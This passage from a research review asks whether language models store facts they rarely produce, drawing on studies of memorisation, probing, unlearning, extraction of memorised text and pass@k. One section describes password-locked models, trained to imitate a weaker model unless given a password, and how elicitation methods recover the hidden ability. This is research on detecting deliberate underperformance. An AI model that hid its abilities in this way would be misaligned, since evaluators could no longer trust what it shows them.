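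The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies, repeating the text hundreds of times, until the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. By the time of this test, the models had memorised the text that contained the answers and had seen thousands of examples of how to answer.

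The results depended on how varied the biographies were:

| Training text about each person | Correct answers about the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, shuffled | 96.6% |
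| One biography, with the questions mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

Even the 9.7% average overstates how well the models did. The models got 33% of the birth dates right, which accounts for more than half of that average, and some of the rest could come from guessing common answers. Using a model five times as large and more passes through the text did not fix the problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They had a model read a biography and tried to predict the person's employer from its hidden states at several points. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model had apparently learned, for example, that someone with a particular birth date, university and subject works at Meta, without linking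 Meta to the person's name. The probe did better on birth dates because they came straight after the name. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before the model had read any of them.

So a model's parameters can store a fact in a form that an ordinary question doesn't retrieve, because the question gives only the name. Calderon and colleagues tested for encoding with primed questions, which supply the preceding text that such a model needs. Some of the facts they classed as encoded but not recalled may be stored this way.

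Allen-Zhu and Li also found that training a model on varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, improved its answers about people with only one biography. Training on many texts about famous bands might therefore help a language model store a single sentence about a folk trio in a more usable form.

These tests used only the model's preferred answer to each question, so they don't show how probable the right answers were when it failed.

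### Bringing out facts learned by rote

Later work found that memorised facts are sometimes much easier to bring out. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had language models memorise invented facts in which a meaningless token replaced the relation, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts, such as who Gene Finley's mother is, and tested them on the rest.

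The main model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, memorised 100 facts for each of five relations. At that stage, 36% of its answers to ordinary questions contained the right name. After a single pass through 50 of the facts, all asked in the same wording, it gave the right name for 76% of the facts it had not practised. In one test on authors, practising a single fact raised it to about the same level.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer. In wordings the model had not been trained on, the average rose from about 0 to 17%. This is good evidence that a model can store a fact and still give the right answer a tiny probability when asked an ordinary question. The extra training couldn't have supplied the missing answers, and the probabilities did not rise when the researchers asked unrelated questions. But the model had been trained on each fact 20 times in a fixed form, while a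 real model's training data might mention a trio's label only once.

These facts might have been easier to bring out than the biographies because the models had already learned ordinary language, or because each name stood right next to its answer. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) partly checked the first explanation in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, where they taught biographies with a fixed sentence order to three models that had already learned ordinary language. Training on the biographies first and the questions afterwards still worked badly. Mixing the two raised accuracy by over 38 percentage points for people whose questions the model had not seen, although the models stored the biographies successfully under both methods. The position of the answer therefore looks like the more important reason.

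Zhang and colleagues compared a model's hidden states when it read a fact in a biography with its states when it read a question about the same fact. The model usually failed to recall the fact when the two sets of states were too different. For one of the six details, the similarity passed the threshold for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after training in two stages.

### Planted facts in ordinary training data

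Models trained only on biographies differ greatly from commercial ones. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead inserted invented biographies into a large collection of web text and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The biographies that appeared zero times serve as a control, since any right answers about those people must be guesses.

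With 16 copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection gave nearly all the missing details when the prompt contained most of the biography, but did much worse when it contained only the name. At high numbers of copies, paraphrasing the biographies instead of repeating them helped the model give more details from the name alone, as one would expect from the earlier experiments.

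The researchers also planted questions from PopQA together with their answers, and a single copy raised accuracy on those questions. One mention can therefore have a detectable effect on average accuracy over many questions, but the average doesn't show which individual answers were right because of the mention.

The Hubble models are public, so anyone could use them to test directly whether rare right answers come from stored facts. A researcher could sample 128 answers to each question about people whose biographies appeared once in the training data, then do the same for people whose biographies never appeared. Any excess of correct answers in the first group would come from what the model had stored.

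When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer reproduced them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues describe this as forgetting, but stress that their tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. One model could hardly match a username to the right personality description, but when given the description, it picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time.

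### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers can also hide something in a model and see which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Because the models still did well with the password, the researchers knew the ability was there and could measure how much of it other methods restored.

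Training the models on a few good examples helped, but giving them worked examples in the prompt did not. For the tasks that need a long answer, training repeatedly on a single example often restored most of the ability. The exam questions, which are the closest of the four tasks to factual questions, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

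Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It restored most of the ability to write code and find mistakes when the locked model was already right some of the time. It worked badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were few right answers to reward. It restored no ability when the locked model produced random tokens, because there was nothing to reward.

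In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on SimpleQA. The same kind of training failed to bring out an ability that the locked models certainly had, so the SimpleQA result is weak evidence that those facts were missing.

The successes are harder to apply to facts. A password-locked model has something like a switch, and one example can flip it for every problem. Training on only one kind of mathematics problem restored performance on the other kinds almost completely, and training on code could restore some mathematical ability. There may be no such switch for a folk trio's label, since an example about another band would not necessarily strengthen a weak link between the trio and Larkfield.

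Greenblatt and colleagues list similar concerns. A natural failure may depend on more complicated features of the context than the presence of a password. Their locked models also imitated weak attempts at the task, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. The models had been specially trained in the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to bring back. To test whether locking a finished model made their results too optimistic, the researchers locked a toy model from the start of its training. Unlocking it took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

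### Forgetting without a lock

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. By the end, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts if every fact had been taught by repeating one statement, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

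In a separate experiment, the model retained 44–48% accuracy on an earlier fact when the next ten facts were taught with varied examples, but only 8–9% when they were taught as repeated statements. Varying the examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

The researchers then checked whether the forgotten facts had left a trace. For each fact, they measured the log-probability of a sentence stating it:

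share of the gain retained = (log-probability at the end − log-probability before learning) ÷ (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning)

In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements, but it still retained a median of 69% of the gain in log probability. For example, if learning had raised a sentence's probability from one in a million to one in ten, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at about 1 in 350.

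This result is close to what one would expect if rare right answers are the remains of facts that a model once knew well. But the researchers measured the probability of a statement, not of an answer to a question. The later facts also used the same kinds of statement, so some of the retained gain could come from the model learning their general style. Measuring the change in probability for similar but untaught statements would show how much of the gain comes from style.

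### Facts that appear once in the training data

Planted facts are artificial, and researchers usually repeat them many times. *LUMOS* examines real facts that may appear only once in a model's training data. It uses the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The researchers searched that data for the names of people, places and other entities, then wrote multiple-choice questions about entities named very often and entities named exactly once. They added questions about events after 25 March 2025, which could not have been in the training data.

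The study's main result is that models encode rare facts with "high separability (84%)" but express them only 54% of the time. Both figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model and entities that appear once. They measure different things, so they don't show that the model has stored 84% of the facts and fails to produce 30% of them.

The 54% is how often the model picks the correct answer from four options, so chance is 25%. The 84% is the average score a probe gives to the right answers. A useless probe that scored every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would get the same figure. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly and rely on rankings instead, but rankings of unlike scores don't solve the problem.

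The researchers also report a second probe, which makes the comparison fairer because it has to choose one of the four options. The table includes this probe's results on the current-events set, one of the two sets of later questions, before the researchers removed any questions that a model could answer.

| Model size | Entities appearing once: model | Entities appearing once: probe | Later events: model | Later events: probe |
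|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

For the smallest model, the probe's lead on rare facts shrinks from about 30 points to 22. Some of that lead may come from sampling, because ten of the model's 11 answers to each question were random draws at temperature 1, while the probe's answer was always the option it scored highest. On average, about a quarter of the model's answers differed from the one it gave most often.

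The questions about later events are a bigger problem for the claim that the probe reveals stored facts, because most of their answers can't have been in the training data. The probe beat the smallest model by almost 20 points on these questions too, and in the two larger models its lead was bigger for later events than for rare facts. Some of the questions may be answerable from older knowledge, or the right option may look more plausible. On the other set of later questions, the probe's lead was smaller, between 4 and 13 points.

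To remove questions the models could answer, the researchers asked the questions again without options and kept only those that all three models got wrong in all 11 attempts. On the remaining questions about current events, the probe for the smallest model still chose the correct option 52.9% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the model itself. A probe can evidently do better than a model's answers for reasons other than stored facts.

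The model's own accuracy on rare facts, 53.6%, gives only limited support to the idea that a single mention can be enough, because it is just 6 points higher than the same model's accuracy on current events absent from its training data. The comparison is also rough, since the two sets of questions came from different sources. A better control would use the same kinds of question about similar entities that the training data never mentioned.

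Even the counts are uncertain, because the search matched only exact names. If a band appeared once under its full name and ten times under a nickname, the search would count only one of the eleven appearances.

### One fact in six formats

Because *LUMOS* tests recognition with four options, its results may not apply to questions without options. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested how far facts carry over between such question formats. They followed 230 well-known facts, such as countries' capitals and musicians' instruments, through 105 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during its training.

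They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings for each. They counted a fact as available in a format if the right answer's first token had an average chance-adjusted probability above 0.6. They counted the model as competent in a format once at least a quarter of the facts were available in it.

If all formats draw on the same stored fact, it should be available in a new format by the later of two points:

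- when the fact first becomes available in any other format
- when the model becomes competent in the new format

Suppose the model can name France's capital when asked an open question after 85,000 training steps, and becomes competent at multiple choice after 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. Elhelo and colleagues could test this prediction in 1,031 cases, and it failed in 47.9% of them. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the prediction failed in 50.3% of cases.

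| Format | Facts available by the expected point |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 31.9% |
| Choose the option that is wrong | 41.9% |
| Fill in a blank | 47.4% |
| Answer an open question | 49.7% |
| Judge a statement true or false | 65.3% |
| Choose the right option | 72.3% |

Facts that the model could produce usually carried over to other formats better than facts it could only recognise, so multiple-choice results, including those in *LUMOS*, are a poor guide to whether a model could name the answer unaided.

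The failures could occur even if the model stores a single copy of each fact and uses it in every format. A weak trace could be enough to pick "Paris" from a list but not to complete a sentence. A format also counts as competent once a quarter of the facts are available in it, so harder facts could become available later. Elhelo and colleagues tested a version of the shared-store idea in which each fact and each format adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of the right answer. The data clearly contradicted this version, but a shared store could follow a more complex rule. For instance, log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so well-learned facts would bunch together near zero in easy formats and spread out in hard ones.

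In their second experiment, they searched four other models directly for separate parts, meaning small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format and for little else. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a group for a country's official language reduced accuracy in the chosen format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

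They also replaced the country's name with meaningless letters, then restored only the chosen components to the states they had when the name was present. This recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy. However, those components might carry an answer that the model had looked up elsewhere, so the result is consistent with either separate copies of the fact or separate routes to a shared one. The search also rewarded groups of components that did not affect other formats, so it would tend to miss components that all the formats share.

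A right answer that is rare in one format may be common in another. A model that answers an open question with "Larkfield" once in 128 attempts might correctly complete "The trio's only album came out on" far more often, or less often. But the experiments on components used only facts that the models answered well in every format, so they don't show how a model would handle a fact it had learned only weakly.

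Reasoning seems to use the other routes. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components for the question's format reduced accuracy on landmarks' countries by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11–31% when it reasoned first. This could be one reason why reasoning helped models in the earlier tests recover facts they had failed to recall directly.

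## Extraction and unlearning tests

Researchers who study privacy, copyright and safety treat even a rare correct answer as a warning sign. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to forget someone's home address, and it still gives the address once in 128 replies. Many researchers would take this as proof that the address is still in the parameters. Whether they are right depends on how often a model that had never seen the address would produce it.

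### How many attempts a passage takes

The usual test for memorised text gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that this test can miss text the model reproduces quite often. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage. Greedy decoding matched the next 36 tokens, then went wrong because the correct token was only the second most probable. Every later token in the original was the most probable one given the original text before it. When the model sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole 50-token ending.

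Hayes and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable if *n* attempts have a probability of at least *p* of producing it at least once. If *q* is the chance of success on a single attempt, the condition is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* ≥ *p*, or equivalently *n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)

At 16.2%, the first success takes about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At Larkfield's 0.8%, it would take 373 attempts to reach the same 95%. Multiplying the token probabilities gives *q* directly, without running any attempts.

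The researchers leave *n* and *p* open because the acceptable risk depends on the information. Someone who extracts a credit card number may be able to check it elsewhere, so one success in many attempts could be enough to do harm. But the definition measures only how easily a piece of text can be extracted, and doesn't establish that the model produced it from memory.

### Books inside open models

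*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the same measure to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They counted the second half of a window as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly when given the first half.

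Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but the passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and 49% of *The Alchemist*. At a stricter threshold of 1%, they still covered 91% of the Harry Potter book, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta over its training data. The researchers also got the model to generate nearly the whole Harry Potter book, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D".

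A 0.1% chance is very high for a 50-token passage. To reach it, a model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across all fifty tokens, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. The researchers ran the same procedure on a novel published after Llama's training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even 10^−15, which is a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

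A 0.1% chance of producing the correct one-word answer may not be evidence that a model knows it. A model that knew nothing about the folk trio and picked at random from a thousand record labels would name Larkfield 0.1% of the time.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They compute the model's probabilities for passages of the same kind that it can't have seen, and set a threshold that very few of those passages exceed. A training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is above that threshold.

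The test used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data's cutoff. The model received 50 tokens from each passage and continued the text by greedy decoding.

| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
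| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the 10-token endings that appeared memorised could have been predictable text. The contrast between 10-token and 50-token endings was even greater with exact probabilities than with greedy decoding. Keeping false positives rare required a probability threshold of 95% for a 10-token ending, but only about nine in a million for a 50-token one.

Short answers can still be evidence. Fifty tokens of a Wikipedia article make the next ten much easier to predict, but a question about an obscure trio gives few clues to its label, so the guess rate for "Larkfield" could be much lower.

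The same test shows that a model can store text it would practically never produce. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors, and used the results to set probability thresholds above which a 50-token passage counts as memorised. These thresholds were between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages it would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book. Producing a passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

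The passages just above the threshold are the weakest evidence, because each threshold comes from a single comparison book. When the required probability is 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still meets it, so the main result doesn't depend on those passages.

Some studies count much shorter matches. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises the study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study counted any run of five matching words, pooled matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but objects that it didn't test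 books the models had never seen. Current and prospective plaintiffs have asked Cooper about citing the study in copyright cases.

Personal details raise the same problem because many are short and some are easy to guess. A work email address, for example, often contains its owner's name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reported leaks in 32 languages and found that models reconstructed far fewer details when the prompt no longer contained revealing parts of the answer.

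### Sampling from models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model while leaving its other abilities intact. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch without that information, which *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes as the common gold standard. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so many evaluators only check the unlearned model's greedy answers to questions.

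In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled many answers from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some of its sampled answers were right. For each question, Scholten and colleagues calculated an upper confidence bound on the chance that the next sampled answer would be right, and this bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound suits someone who needs a guarantee against leaks, but it overstates what the model has been shown to leak. Even 28 samples with no right answers would give a 95% bound just above 10%.

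In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) scored unlearned models by the most revealing of *k* answers. When each answer is either right or wrong, this is the same calculation as pass@k. They trained a small Llama model on all of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, then made it forget 20 of the authors. They drew 200 answers per question at temperature 1, without excluding any tokens from sampling. In the table, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the paper's own.

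| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| After RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the bottom row undermines much of their evidence. A model that had never encountered the authors still scored 62.2% with 128 answers, because many of the facts can be guessed (an author's field of study, for instance) and because marking errors accumulate over so many answers. Compared with that model, NPO scored only about 12 points higher and BLUR-NPO scored lower.

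One of their examples from another dataset shows how such a guess can happen. The question is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. A model trained without the news article produced "669" in one of 64 samples, presumably because it is a natural guess after reading "666".

By contrast, RULE's 4.1% is oddly low, since a model that merely lacked the facts would have guessed far more of them correctly. RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers, picks out those that reveal the facts and trains the model not to give them. The model may have learned to avoid those particular answers, which would mean its parameters still contain information about them. Or it may have stopped giving plausible answers to such questions altogether. Counting how often it gives equally plausible wrong answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

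### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal in a way that also covers avoidance. Unlearning has removed a fact only if the final parameters would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had forgotten the year should have ended up with parameters that differ only by chance. Formally, the mutual information between the parameters and the answer should be zero.

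Nobody can check this directly, so they devised a test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so the retraining shouldn't have supplied the missing answers. They then calculated:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

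For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, provided the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. The multiple-choice format slightly inflates this rate, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, random guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of 31%. In that case, a rate of 88% would still bring the unlearned model more than four-fifths of the way from chance back to the original score.

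This is strong evidence that most of the facts stayed in the model's parameters. As in the reinforcement learning experiments of Yang and colleagues, training on some facts improved answers about others, but here the researchers knew that the model had been able to answer before. They used randomly generated birthdays to check whether training on some facts leaked information about others. After training on four fifths of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, not far above chance.

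The result for the birthdays was less clear when the researchers taught them to the model and then made it forget them. Recovery was high for one unlearning method but below 35% for the other two. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short period of extra training are easier to erase. That is a reason for caution about TOFU, because models also learn its facts about fictional authors this way.

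They also built a model that certainly still held the birthdays, much as other researchers have trained models to show an ability only when given a password. They taught the birthdays using only the first half of the network's layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide only some of the birthdays. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so it can undo even fairly selective hiding. It might still fail if a network hid each fact in a different place, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that a fact is gone.

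Later work has found the same weakness by other means. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods and reports that they tend either to leave knowledge that a prompt can recover by emphasising keywords, or to damage the model much more widely.

As with the password-locked models, these results may not apply to a fact that a model only learned weakly, because there may be no suppression for retraining to remove.

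### A million queries

A right answer that appears once in 128 attempts is nearly useless to one person, even one who asks 128 times. But if a million people each ask once, about 7,800 will get it, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 10^3,000. Similarly, if a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a book passage when given the text before it, about 1,000 of a million people who entered that text would get the passage.

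In practice, people ask different questions, each with its own chance of producing a given kind of output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one such output in *n* queries as:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. An output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on every query has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries but is almost certain to appear in a million. Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues measured those in small tests and extrapolated. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

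If a model gives out someone's phone number, it makes little difference to that person whether the model remembered the number or guessed it. A large count of correct answers can't establish which happened, because more queries produce more lucky guesses as well as more remembered answers.

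## What the low-probability-tail account assumes

Someone who gets "Larkfield" from a model once in 128 attempts may conclude that the model knows the trio's label and merely has trouble producing it. Yang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. After reinforcement learning, their models gave right answers that they had rarely or never given before, which the researchers describe as "stranded in the low-probability tail" until training brought them out. The argument has four steps:

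1. Before training, a model occasionally gives the right answer to many of the questions it usually gets wrong.
2. After training, many of those right answers become its first choice.
3. The training never supplied the facts in the test.
4. The model must therefore have stored those facts already, and training only made them easier to reach.

The conclusion holds only if nothing else could have produced the same results. Lucky guesses, errors in marking and changes in how a model words its answers could each explain some of them.

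### Whether a rare answer is about the subject

Kalai and colleagues describe an idealised model that has memorised every fact in its training data and has no information about any others. Asked about an unseen fact, it either answers "I don't know" or picks at random from the plausible answers. If there are 1,000 plausible record labels and the model never abstains, the right one appears in 0.1% of single answers and 12% of 128-sample runs. The model is also perfectly calibrated by the paper's measure, so good calibration doesn't show that a model's rare right answers come from memory.

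Real models can guess more skilfully than that, so even an answer that recurs across several wordings of a sentence may be a guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) had three models complete sentences about people with computer-generated names. They collected more than 8,000 cases per model in which an answer was among the model's top three in at least five wordings of a sentence. The models could not have memorised anything about these people, so they must have relied on cues such as a Korean-sounding name.

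Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and earlier studies had treated as remembered. They judged that 510 of the correct answers probably relied on such cues, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have likely memorised. If so many of a model's first choices can be right without memory, we need separate evidence that an answer appearing once in 128 attempts concerns this particular trio.

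### How often the judge could be wrong

In Yang and colleagues' check of their judge model, it accepted none of the 80 answers that people rejected. But a judge that wrongly accepts 3.7% of wrong answers would still have a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 80:

(1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 5%

The check therefore can't rule out error rates below about 3.7%. At that rate, a model that never gave the right answer would appear to give it nearly five times in 128 samples, on average.

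Another of their results suggests a lower maximum for the judge's error rate. About 18% of the training questions had no accepted answer in 128 samples. If the judge were equally likely to accept any wrong answer, an error rate above 1.3% would leave fewer than 18% of questions without an accepted answer. Even a 1.3% rate would produce an average of 1.7 false acceptances per 128 wrong answers, so marking errors could still explain a single accepted answer.

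Wrong answers accepted as correct can't explain the overall gain. Llama 3.1 8B gained 16 percentage points on Natural Questions, and accepting 3.7% of its wrong answers would add only about two points.

Wrongly rejected answers matter more, because the judge rejected a smaller share of right answers after training, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat.

### What 40 draws can find

Training on questions with no right answers in 128 samples recovered most of the full gain. Yang and colleagues explain that right answers still turn up occasionally during training, and that the rewards then amplify them. But by their stated settings, training draws only 40 answers to each question, less than a third of the 128 that had included no right answer.

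| True rate of right answers | Chance of none in 128 samples | Chance of at least one in 40 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.4% |

The last column assumes that the rate stays the same throughout training. But learning from other questions can raise it, and right answers that were once too rare to appear in 40 draws then start to earn rewards. The rising rewards on these questions may therefore come partly from a general improvement in the model. It might recall facts more easily, but it might also have become better at guessing or at putting its answers in the expected form.

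### Better guesses

Yang and colleagues' filter left in test questions that shared only their answer with a training question, as in the pair "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" It also checked each test question against at most ten similar training questions. Rescoring the test without any question whose answer was also a training answer would show how much the remaining overlap affects the score, and wouldn't require training another model.

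The reward also encourages guessing. "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that used to decline some questions could gain points just by naming a label. In experiments by Atmakuru and Goyal, rewarding answers whose reasoning contained a false statement made models about 7% less likely to abstain later when asked about that statement. Ma and Hewitt trained a model to reason before answering and remark that it sometimes seemed to "just guess more accurately after brief reasoning".

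### Better-formed answers

A model can also score higher by giving the same answers in a different form. *Same Answer, New Box* measured this effect in models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. When programs copied from public code read the answers, the trained models in four pairs scored an average of 22.5 percentage points higher than the untrained ones. The untrained models had mostly stated their answers in ordinary text, while the trained ones more often put them in the box where most of these programs looked first. When a single program that recognised both forms read all the answers, the average gain fell to 4.0 points. In a larger pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from the change in form.

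Yang and colleagues' judge doesn't depend on boxes, but it accepts only answers with all the important information. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) uses as an example a question from Natural Questions about when anyone was last on the moon. The reference answer is "December 1972". Yang and colleagues' prompt asks for an answer "as concise as possible", so a model that knows the full date might answer "1972" every time, and the judge might reject all 128 answers.

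If every sampled answer gave a date without the month and was marked wrong, the fact would appear completely inaccessible, although the model had produced most of it. Training the model to include the month would correct the answer, and the improvement would carry over to facts outside the training set. This could explain some of the questions that went from no correct answers in 128 samples to a correct first choice. Reading the 128 rejected answers to each of these questions would show how many.

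### When two curves meet

The pass@k scores before and after training were nearly equal at 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the untrained model could already reach most of the same facts. But the scores can also converge when a model is only guessing. Suppose a set of questions asks for the birth years of people the model has no record of. Before training, it guesses evenly among 50 years. During training, it learns that the people in such questions tend to come from a particular period, so it guesses among ten years that include the right one.

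| Attempts | Guessing among 50 years | Guessing among 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 16 | 28% | 81% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 256 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Training makes a large difference with few attempts and almost none with 256, although the model never stored any of the birth years.

When a language model solves a math problem, researchers can read its written reasoning to check whether a correct answer was lucky. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and manually checked their reasoning. In one set of hard problems, the base model solved 25, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached right answers through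 flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k. Yang and colleagues' models give only a short answer, so their reasoning can't be checked this way.

Two models can get the same total score by solving different questions, so *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares models on each problem separately. In one example, a model solved a competition problem in 53 of 64 attempts and in 52 of another 64, while a second model failed all 128. Comparing Yang and colleagues' models in the same way would show whether the untrained model eventually gets the same questions right as the trained one.

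### Frequency and strength of storage

Yang and colleagues warn that the frequency of a right answer is "not intended to prove whether a fact is stored or absent". But they describe low-frequency answers as suppressed knowledge, which assumes that the answers come from stored facts.

Even when a fact has left a trace in the model, how often the model gives the answer under one prompt is a poor measure of the trace's strength, because that frequency also depends on how likely the answer would have been without the trace. Suppose a training sentence adds 3 to the model's score for the right label, which multiplies the label's odds by e^3, or about 20. If Larkfield would otherwise have had a probability of 0.04%, the trace raises it to 0.8%. If the right label were a famous one that would otherwise have had a probability of 5%, the same trace would raise it to 51% and make it the model's first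 choice.

Success rates are also a poor guide to what training can achieve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to versions of an OLMo model saved at different points during its original training. Two versions each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems beforehand. Afterwards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. Arithmetic is a skill rather than a collection of separate facts, but the result shows that equal success rates don't necessarily mean equal underlying ability.

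The model may not have a single stored fact for training to reach. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts available in one question format were often unavailable in another. In the final version of their model, the combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the log-probability of right answers, beyond the separate effects of each. Training might therefore create a new connection between the question and information stored for another format. The information would have been in the parameters before training, but saying that training had only improved access to an existing answer would be misleading.

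### The case for stored knowledge

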